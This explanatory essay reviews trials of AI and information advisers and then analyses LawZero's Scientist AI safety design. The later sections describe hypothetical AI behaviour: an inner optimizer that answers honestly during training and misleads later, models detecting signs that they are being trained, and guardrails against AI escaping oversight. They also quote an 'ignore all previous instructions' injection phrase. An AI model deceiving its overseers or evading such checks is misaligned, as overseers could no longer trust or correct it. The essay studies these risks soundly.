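Many farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, must plant before they know when the rain will start. About 80% of the state's rain falls during the monsoon, and its arrival date varies by weeks from year to year. An early monsoon makes for a better growing season, especially for cash crops such as cotton.

In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues ran a trial in 250 villages, which they report in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025). They offered a forecast of the monsoon's arrival to 100 villages chosen at random, offered insurance against late rain to another 50, and kept the other 100 as a control group. The forecast came from a climate institute in Potsdam, about 40 days before the rain. It had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. ICRISAT, a crop research organisation that local farmers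 know and trust, helped to deliver it.

Before sharing the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar to show when they thought the rain would come. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half of the variation was between neighbours in the same village. In the control group, farmers who expected early rain also invested more in their farms.

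The forecast correctly predicted an average year, which was good news for farmers who had expected late rain, bad news for those who had expected early rain, and no news for those in between. About two weeks later, expectations in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than in the control villages. Farmers who had expected late rain then invested 0.31 standard deviations more than similar farmers without the forecast (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between farms). Those who had expected early rain invested 0.08 less, a difference small enough to be chance, and those in between changed nothing. This fits Good's theorem, in which evidence has value only if it could change a choice. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), an earlier version of the same team's analysis, farmers who got bad news planted 22% less land, and those who got good news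 spent 34% more on inputs.

The insurance villages are a useful comparison because insurance pays out after late rain but contains no information about when the rain will come. Insurance didn't change farmers' expectations. Those who already expected a good or average season invested more once they were insured, and the pessimists didn't respond.

There is strong evidence that the forecast changed farmers' decisions, but it is less clear how much it improved their lives. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a little over half the gain that other researchers found from a large irrigation scheme. Both results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The farmers who expanded grew more, but their farm profits didn't rise. Those who cut back earned less from farming, though some may have made up for it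 with side businesses. Floods in early July damaged many of the villages, and among farmers who escaped them, harvests and profits followed investment more closely.

The trial also covers a single season in which the forecast was correct, in villages that the researchers chose partly because they had little irrigation. Judging by its 50-year record, the forecast will be off by more than a week in about one year in four. Farmers who trust it will then invest too much or too little, and may ignore the forecast the next year. Still, other trials have found that farmers act on good forecasts. According to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), farmers in Pakistan who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was due, and farmers in Colombia who got weather and price information by text message spent less on labour.

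In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, the economist Robert Jensen found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic thought secondary school would add very little to their earnings, although survey data showed that it added a lot. He told pupils at randomly chosen schools the measured gain in earnings. Over the next four years, they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school, on average, than pupils at the other schools. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, estimates a gain of 0.23 years of schooling for every $100 spent.

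The gain in schooling was uneven. The information changed the poorest boys' expectations about as much as everyone else's, but J-PAL reports no significant increase in their schooling. They now knew that school paid, but their families presumably still couldn't afford it. The claim that school pays is also open to some doubt, because a comparison of people who finished school with people who didn't partly reflects what sort of person finishes.

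Jensen's message wouldn't help everywhere. Berry and Coffman (2012) surveyed a population whose beliefs about schooling and wages were already quite accurate for people who find work. But their respondents greatly underestimated the chance of finding work, especially for the highly educated. A campaign about jobs might have changed their minds, since they already knew what a campaign about wages would have told them. An adviser therefore has to find out which belief is mistaken. In principle, a chatbot can do that better than a leaflet because it can ask people what they believe.

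### When the facts arrive and little changes

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, tested whether facts would change what people want from their government. They gave about 4,000 respondents interactive, personalised information online about US income inequality, the link between top tax rates and economic growth, and the estate tax. The information strongly affected whether people saw inequality as a problem but only slightly changed which taxes and transfers they supported.

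The estate tax was the exception. When respondents learned how few estates are large enough to owe it, support for the tax doubled. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute this to respondents having been extremely misinformed beforehand. Like the Dominican boys, they had been badly wrong about a fact that bore directly on their choice.

The experiment doesn't establish that the rest of the dispute over redistribution is a value conflict. In follow-up work on another 6,000 people, low trust in government explained part of the weak effect. Prompting people to think badly of the government substantially reduced their support for transfer programmes. Someone who thinks inequality is a serious problem can consistently oppose a new tax because they also think the government would waste the money, which is a belief the survey didn't correct. The results also come from survey answers, which may not match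 how people would vote.

In a *Nature Reviews Psychology* review, *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) combined meta-analyses from many fields on what determines behaviour and which attempts to change it work. They then ranked the attempts by what they target in the individual. Programmes that target knowledge had the least impact, followed by those that target general skills, general attitudes, beliefs and emotions, in that order.

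This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the premise that people mostly lack knowledge, though it bears on advisory AI less directly than it first appears. The review covers efforts to promote behaviour that benefits individuals and society, and the people targeted may not have wanted to change. A leaflet on the dangers of smoking gives little instrumental knowledge to a smoker who already knows them and has no plans to quit. The ranking also separates knowledge from beliefs, and the farmers and the schoolboys arguably belong with beliefs, because they changed their minds about what one particular choice would pay. The ranking does count against the hope that general education, delivered to people who haven't asked for it, will change much by itself.

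### Patients with a chatbot

A person who consults an AI adviser has to describe the problem to it and then decide what to do with the answer. In the largest trial covered here that used a chatbot as the adviser, both steps went badly.

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and revised them until they all agreed on the right response, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers gave each participant one or two scenarios and asked what care was needed and which conditions might be responsible. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally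 use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios with no person involved, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

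The researchers also searched the transcripts to see how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

| Model | Right level of care, working alone | Relevant condition named, working alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

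On average, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the answers models gave on their own, about 69% of their conversations with people, and barely a third of people's final answers. The larger drop therefore came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The drop between the first two of those figures came partly from what people typed. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed and a doctor would have asked for. The rest came out later in only seven of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

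The later loss occurred because participants failed to pick out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and another in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

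The participants were paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary patient. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a health service website is already a good source, and a chatbot might have more to add on rare ones.

### A business mentor on WhatsApp

Doctors can agree beforehand on the right answer to an illness scenario, but there is no such answer for running a small shop, where the test is whether the business makes more money.

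For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Half got free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to offer three to five practical ideas in each reply and to suggest ideas suited to small Kenyan firms, such as raising money from family or a savings group. The other half got a standard business training guide, which almost nobody used.

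Over the following two months, the assistant made no detectable difference on average. But the results differed between firms that had been doing well and firms that hadn't, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Among firms that started below the median, owners with the assistant had revenues and profits about 8% lower than similar owners without it. Among firms that started above the median, revenues and profits were about 15% higher with the assistant. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, whose confidence interval just includes zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker firms did nearly 10% worse and says only that the stronger ones "may have benefited".

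The researchers found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions, which would have been the obvious explanation. They trained a program to guess from an owner's messages whether the firm was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's replies. On average, owners in both groups received more than 20 suggestions, on similar subjects.

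Stronger and weaker owners acted on different advice. When asked how they had changed their businesses, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned price cuts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among weaker owners with it. A shop that cuts its prices and sells no more than before earns less. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in their internet café.

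The weaker owners resemble the farmer who trusts a forecast too much. They received a couple of dozen suggestions, some good for their business and some bad, and had no reliable way to tell them apart. This may also be why the Kenyan result is the opposite of what earlier experiments with AI help found, which was that the weakest workers usually gained most. Those experiments gave people narrow tasks, such as writing a press release, where a worker could use the AI's output more or less unchanged.

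The account of how owners chose is exploratory, since the researchers built it from short survey answers after seeing the main result. The trial doesn't rule out another explanation, that weaker firms could see which ideas were best but had no money to try them, while price cuts need no money up front. The owners also reported their own profits.

### What newer models are likely to change

Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both trials. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The 56% figure therefore doesn't show how well a current model judges the urgency of an illness.

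The other findings don't become outdated in the same way. The chatbot users did worse than the models alone because they left out information and missed some of what the chatbot told them, and a model that diagnoses better doesn't automatically fix either problem. A newer model could, if its makers trained it to question the user before answering and to commit to a best guess instead of listing possibilities. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether this will help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get out of it.

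Their results also suggest that only a trial with people can show whether an adviser helps people. Each model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the same conditions barely predicted how well its users would do. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real participants did, and they did well on different scenarios.

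Several such trials are recent or under way, most of them with business owners. Anderson (2026) registered one in Kampala, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, in which half the participants get a model customised to help them understand their customers. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* is a trial planned to run until July 2027 on whether an AI adviser leads unregistered firms to register. IPA's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* describes a pilot in Tanzania in which 1,200 business owners can ask a chatbot about loans by voice, in their own language. The Ugandan trial is the closest in design to the Kenyan one and could show whether a later model still hurts the weakest firms.

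### Novices in a laboratory

The people in these trials all wanted something harmless. Governments and AI companies also want to know how much an AI adviser would help someone who lacked the skills for a dangerous project, such as a member of a group like Aum Shinrikyo. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested this with ordinary volunteers in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some of 153 novices to get help from mid-2025 AI models and compared how many in each group completed a core set of biology tasks. Both groups had little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. The AI's help made no significant difference to how many finished.

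Tests done on a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and computer tasks, with or without a language model. Accuracy rose from about 5% with ordinary internet access to over 17% with the model, and on many of the tests the novices came close to human experts or beat them. Part of the difference is probably that a question on a screen requires only an answer, which the model can supply, while a laboratory task also requires manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong.

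The laboratory result is only weakly reassuring. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and the models it tested are more than a year old. The participants were also novices, and people with partial training might get more out of the same advice, as the stronger Kenyan firms did.

### Three gaps between knowledge and results

"People fail because they don't know how" can describe three situations, and an AI adviser would do something different in each.

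Sometimes the knowledge does not exist. Before climate scientists published the Potsdam forecasting method in 2016, no one could tell a farmer in Telangana a month ahead when the monsoon would arrive. The national forecast covers its arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of India, which has almost no connection with when it arrives elsewhere. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes farmers who heard that the monsoon had reached Kerala and then waited until the rain reached them, by which time it could be too late to change crops. Better distribution of the old forecast wouldn't have helped them. AI can help by making discoveries, and has started to. In May and June 2025, about 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states received forecasts produced by an AI system. The monsoon behaved unusually that year, and the forecasts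 were right.

In other cases the knowledge exists but does not reach the people who need it. The Potsdam forecast was six years old when the trial began. J-PAL notes that good forecasts often fail to reach small farmers, and fewer than 10% of those in the Telangana sample got their weather information from the government or its farm advisers. Most relied on one another, but that worked poorly too. In villages where some farmers had the forecast, Burlig and colleagues found no change in the expectations of their untreated neighbours. Delivery also takes care. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a comparison in the 2025 programme in the state of Odisha between farmers who got only text messages and farmers who also got recorded voice calls. The researchers asked whether people remembered and understood the message before asking whether they had planted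 differently.

A cheap AI adviser on every phone may be enough for people who have a question, but the Indian farmers, the Dominican boys and the Americans who misjudged the estate tax hadn't asked anything. Researchers had worked out what they were wrong about and told them. A boy who is sure that school doesn't pay has no reason to ask a machine whether it does, so an oracle wouldn't correct him unless he happened to raise the subject. An adviser that volunteers information could reach him, but someone would have to decide what it should bring up.

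Finally, people may have the knowledge and not use it. The poorest Dominican families are the clearest example, and another is the survey respondents who came to see inequality as a serious problem but, for whatever reason, still didn't want the taxes. The British participants are harder to classify. A relevant condition appeared on the screen in about two-thirds of their conversations, but usually beside one or two wrong ones, and a person who can't pick the right answer from a short list doesn't really know it. A better adviser could still supply the missing knowledge to them, and perhaps to the weaker Kenyan firms, by explaining how to tell good suggestions from bad.

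Explaining again what school is worth wouldn't do much for a family that can't pay for it. The charity GiveDirectly has tried supplying money and advice together. In *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, it reports that it gave people in rural Rwanda about $1,000 each and offered 832 of them a chatbot they could ask anything. It expected questions about the programme, spending plans and business. People did ask about these, but they soon asked about family conflicts too.

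## Whether understanding can be separated from wanting

The second premise of the case for advisory AI is that a system could understand far more about the world than people do and still have no wants, like a monsoon forecast or a leaflet about wages. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought an AI would need goals even to decide how to think. The most developed defence of the premise is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025.

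LawZero takes its inspiration from physics. The law of gravity predicts where an apple will land, regardless of who is under the tree. LawZero hopes to build a machine that predicts the effects of drugs and climate policies, and the behaviour of people and other AI systems, without favouring any outcome.

### Three parts of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the same three parts as Bengio and Cohen's 2025 paper: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A scale has few affordances, since it can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the hardest to define. In the paper, a system counts as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning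 to losing.

Fornasiere and colleagues' example of a system without goals is a classifier that learns only to match what it observes. Such a classifier might estimate the probability that an email is spam, for a type of email that is spam 30% of the time. If training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, its best answer is 30%. If its makers count every spam email twice, its best answer becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. This shift towards "spam" has nothing to do with the evidence, and they would call it a preference.

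Language models are harder to classify. On this account, a model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals as a predictor. But people have goals, so the human-like text it generates often looks goal-directed. Developers then add more goals through instructions and training on human approval.

LawZero wants to raise intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that a highly intelligent system with firm goals but no affordances can't affect the world. That is little reassurance about an adviser, because answering is itself an affordance, and the patient in Yudkowsky's example dies because of an answer. They add that a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The safety of an advisory AI therefore depends mostly on keeping goals out of it.

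### Keeping "someone said X" apart from "X"

LawZero sees two problems with training a model on human writing. People write for a purpose, such as selling something or winning an argument, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals. People also write false things, and a model that treats text as true learns them too.

LawZero calls its remedy contextualization. Before training, a program labels direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running computer code as facts. It labels everything else in the data as a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it, and the system would learn from the fact about Ptolemy. If flat-Earth posts flooded the internet, an ordinary language model would drift towards saying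 that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who write such posts.

The system then has to estimate whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues require that, whenever a source asserts X, the system consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the assertion. Suppose a new headache pill has a 20% chance of working, and its manufacturer announces that it works. Manufacturers would say this 95% of the time if the pill worked and 90% of the time if it didn't, so the announcement raises the estimate only to 21%. An independent laboratory would make the same announcement for 80% of pills that work and 5% of those that don't, so its announcement would raise the estimate to 80%.

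Contextualization turns opinions into facts about the people who hold them, so "Red is the best colour" becomes "Yoshua prefers red". Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false, and they don't expect the system to converge on moral truth. Such a system could tell the farmers and other residents of the town with the water shortage how much water each crop needs, but not how much a flowing river is worth.

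So far contextualization is a set of requirements without a finished algorithm. Something has to decide which records are measurements, and an undetected fake measurement would be treated as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and would handle them with data checks and more cautious answers from the system. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, because its training text was never sorted this way.

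### A predictor and a generator that it checks

The core of the Scientist AI is a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

LawZero trains the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a reasoner reaches by starting from an initial opinion, or prior, and updating on all the evidence. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n records, the ideal answer to question y in context x is

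Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor's own estimate is Q(y | x). The training loss measures how far Q is from Pₙ, and it reaches zero only when the two agree on every question. Suppose two theories fit all the evidence equally well, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 30%. The ideal answer is 60%, the average of the two. The predictor would give that answer and have no drive to run an experiment that would show which theory is right.

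Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and never on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, and two teams with different priors would get somewhat different honest predictors from the same data. The designers intend to limit these differences by choosing a broad prior that favours simple explanations.

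Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the predictor can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough computation, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare, such as being more than 95% sure of something when the ideal probability is below 90%. But the proof assumes that training brings the predictor close to the ideal posterior on the questions people will ask, which is most of what a sceptic would want shown.

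A machine that only returns probabilities can't suggest a hypothesis, so LawZero adds a generator (the 2026 safety paper calls it the Explainer). The generator proposes statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. If the question is whether a bridge will survive the winter, the generator might propose that its cables are corroded. If the predictor assigns corrosion a 20% probability, and gives the bridge a 50% chance of surviving with it and a 99% chance without it, the combined answer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 89%. People can then inspect the reasoning as well as the number.

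Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the predictor needs to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them fairly, just as a court can hear a biased witness. This works well for false statements, which the predictor can reject, but omissions are harder. If the generator left out corrosion, for example, the predictor's direct estimate would have to account for it without help.

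### Training that ignores consequences

Accuracy alone doesn't rule out hidden aims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast his team's World Cup result correctly. He can predict a defeat and then play badly.

Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive. Training has this property if it never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out the seemingly harmless practice of releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one that made the fewest errors in use, because this would favour a version whose forecasts helped cause the outcomes they predicted. A company that trained a new predictor each year and kept the design its customers liked best would also break the rule, and commercial habit would push it to do so.

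The rule allows the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but nothing in training depends on whether those consequences would be welcome. If LawZero later observes the effects of an answer, it can add them to the data for a future training run as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal definition of consequence-invariant training with a marker on a number line. The marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The published forecast affects the odds, so any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself accurate. A predictor that wanted the marker at +5 would forecast mostly rightward moves when the marker was below 5 and mostly leftward moves when it was above. A mirror-image predictor would steer towards −5. The evidence from before the forecasts gives no reason to favour +5 over −5, so training must treat the two predictors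 alike. In general, training is consequence-invariant if swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely never changes which predictors it favours.

A predictor that shares this symmetry can't steer towards +5, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they don't analyse. They also say the property is hard to test from a system's answers alone.

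### The safety bound

The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, where "dangerous" is defined in terms of a guardrail around the predictor.

The designers name a harmful event, H, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the predictor estimate how likely H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the user gets "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

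A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than the designers' limit, compared with never answering. With a limit of log 2, for example, it would have to more than double the odds. Since the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor would generally have to underestimate harm repeatedly.

Now imagine all the predictors that the network could become, sorted into narrow bands by loss. Before training, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share within any band. Bengio and colleagues show that, at every step of training,

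chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Whichever band the trained predictor ends up in, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't be higher than that.

The theorem's bound depends heavily on C_bad. Suppose, for illustration, that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training. If training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by 100 million, the bound rises to one in ten, and at a billion the theorem rules nothing out.

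Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be directly computed in practice, so they have to argue that the values are small. For R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of one in 100, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

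Bengio and colleagues use the figure only to give a sense of scale, and it is probably misleading because a neural network's errors tend to share causes. One misconception, such as thinking that it is always safe to agree with a distressed user, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million had that misconception, R_shell would be at least one in a million. They acknowledge a technical version of this problem, noting that their rarity estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions along which the network can vary without much change in loss.

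The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training points towards harm, so training would concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. One proposed test is to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

A simpler result does not depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as that posterior would be. This result, rather than the main theorem, links accuracy to safety. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the main theorem's bound is the same for accurate and inaccurate predictors.

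Bengio and colleagues list a good deal that the theorem leaves out:

- People may deliberately misuse an honest predictor.
- The predictor may make honest mistakes because it had too little data or computing, as long as the mistakes don't line up to produce H.
- The data may not reveal a hazard. The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate, which can itself be wrong.
- Someone may have rigged the prior or the data.
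- Users may craft hostile queries. LawZero expects some built-in protection, because "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote those words.
- Developers may build agents on top of the predictor, or let several predictors interact.

The designers also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rough definition is enough here, because it is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training goal.

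### A chess classifier that becomes a player

One objection to the contrast between a chess engine and a classifier is that a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, then add a line of code that plays the top-rated move. The network would be the same, but people would now call its outputs moves instead of ratings. One critic of the Scientist AI used this case to argue that the line between agents and non-agents is much less sharp than LawZero suggests. The line is similarly blurry for a language model, which "merely" predicts the next word.

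A defender of the design answered that agents are worrying because training has selected their outputs for the results they cause. If the classifier's owner starts playing the lowest-rated move, the classifier keeps giving good moves high ratings, and the owner loses. A system trained to win games would instead learn to give the best move the lowest rating, just as a satnav trained on arrivals would learn to reverse its directions for a driver who does the opposite of what it says.

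The reply is right about where the danger comes from, but the owner of an honest classifier could still turn it into a strong player by adding one line of code. Whether people would choose not to add it is a separate question from whether the classifier wants anything.

The critic agreed that training methods vary widely, from training a system on a company's share price over several years to teaching it only from whether each answer matched a record. For the same amount of computing, matching records is much less likely to produce an agent. But reaching the same ability that way may take more computing, which may itself make an agent more likely. How these effects balance is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between abilities.

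### Learning causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the separate problem that a system that can't act may be unable to learn what causes what. Suppose half of all farms use a new fertiliser, half have high incomes, and 80% of the farms that use the fertiliser have high incomes. The fertiliser may raise incomes, or farmers with high incomes may be the ones who can afford it. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and their predictions differ only if somebody gives the fertiliser to farms at random. If the fertiliser raises incomes, 80% of the farms that receive it will have high incomes, compared with 50% if it doesn't.

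A commenter replied that much causal knowledge is available without experiments, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The essay's author answered that a system relying on this would only be an index of what people already know.

LawZero could better reply that the system can learn from other people's interventions, since the Scientist AI's data would include the results of many randomised experiments like the Telangana trial. The objection still holds for untested questions, where the predictor would have to spread its probability over several explanations. People could ask the system which experiment would distinguish between those explanations, then run it themselves. Relying on people to run experiments would make the system slower and less useful, but it wouldn't give it goals.

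### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

Training rewards what a network does but doesn't directly control how it does it. A network might develop an inner optimizer, an internal process that pursues its own goal. This process could predict accurately during training to avoid being changed, then mislead people when it mattered.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the source of an error. An inner optimizer that wanted H would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and predictors that do so are rare in every band. Training must also include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that it penalizes lying about them.

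This moves the problem into C_bad without solving it. A process that could tell training from real use could answer honestly throughout training and achieve a very low loss. Bengio and colleagues assume that nothing in training favours such a process over an honest predictor with the same loss. That is plausible because the data stay fixed and the network keeps no memory between questions, but nobody has shown it for a real system.

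LawZero's own experiments give some reason for concern. Its *Research* page summarises tests of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers either masked some of a model's internal activity during one sentence or added random noise to it, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to distinguish masking from noise. Developers have used masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it as a sign that it is being trained. They didn't find that any model does so.

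A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is getting a system to report what it believes. Christiano and two colleagues described it in 2021 with the example of an AI guarding a diamond. Thieves take the diamond and tamper with the camera so it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may have represented the theft internally, but if it learned to match what people conclude from the camera, it will report that the diamond is safe.

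Contextualization helps with this case because it treats "a person watching the camera would say the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" as separate statements with separate probabilities. The generator also has to state the grounds for a conclusion, and training penalises grounds that don't support it. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may hold beliefs it can't express as statements.

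### A dilemma about new understanding

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen questions whether a mind can gain a great deal of understanding without its values changing. He argues that if the mind fully absorbs the new understanding, its values will shift. If it doesn't, something else has to interpret and apply the understanding, which makes it a second agent that may conflict with the first.

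People state their values in terms of the concepts they have, so their values can shift when those concepts change. Suppose a charity exists to protect "the giraffe", and geneticists convince it that there are four species of giraffe. It can't afford to protect all four, and its founding aim doesn't determine which to choose. Whatever it decides, it will have a new aim, even though it learned only a fact.

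The other half of the dilemma rests on the idea that understanding is never just a stored object. A computer simulation of a coffee cup doesn't by itself enable anyone to pick up a cup or talk about one. Some mind has to connect the simulation to its other knowledge and work out what the simulation means in new situations. If people don't do this, the machine must, and people will then follow conclusions they can't check. Benson-Tilsen thinks this gives the machine a form of control, and that a program that keeps finding new understanding is likely to be an agent.

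Several things make the dilemma less severe. Benson-Tilsen deliberately uses "values" very broadly, for almost any kind of control that parts of a mind exert on each other or on the world. Such control falls well short of a machine with plans. He also suggests a partial escape, in which people act on new understanding only when it describes the consequences unambiguously in their old terms. The charity could then safely use a new vaccine for giraffes, whatever it thought about species. LawZero's insistence that the predictor use ordinary language helps in the same way, because people already understand the words.

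The dilemma therefore matters little for questions about monsoon dates or headache pills, and much more for discoveries that need concepts nobody has yet, which are the ones people most hope an advanced AI will make. Benson-Tilsen thinks the answer is probably for people to absorb the new understanding, and that their values must somehow be compatible with doing so.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The safety paper that followed in July is theoretical.

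Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is to be a guardrail that blocks actions by other companies' AI systems when it estimates that the chance of harm is too high. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German governments have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing. Nvidia has also donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says it will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

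A public adviser would come later and might be quite limited. Fornasiere and colleagues think two rules may be enough to make one safe. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave, as in "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" The second rule would block a common way of asking for instrumental knowledge, since people often want to know what a good doctor or lawyer would do in their place. A patient would instead have to ask whether a particular treatment would work, which requires having thought of the treatment.

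### Reading knowledge out of a trained network

Another way to separate understanding from wanting is to extract only the knowledge from a system that already has a goal. People would study the trained network and use what they learned, without letting the network act. Researchers sometimes call this approach "microscope AI".

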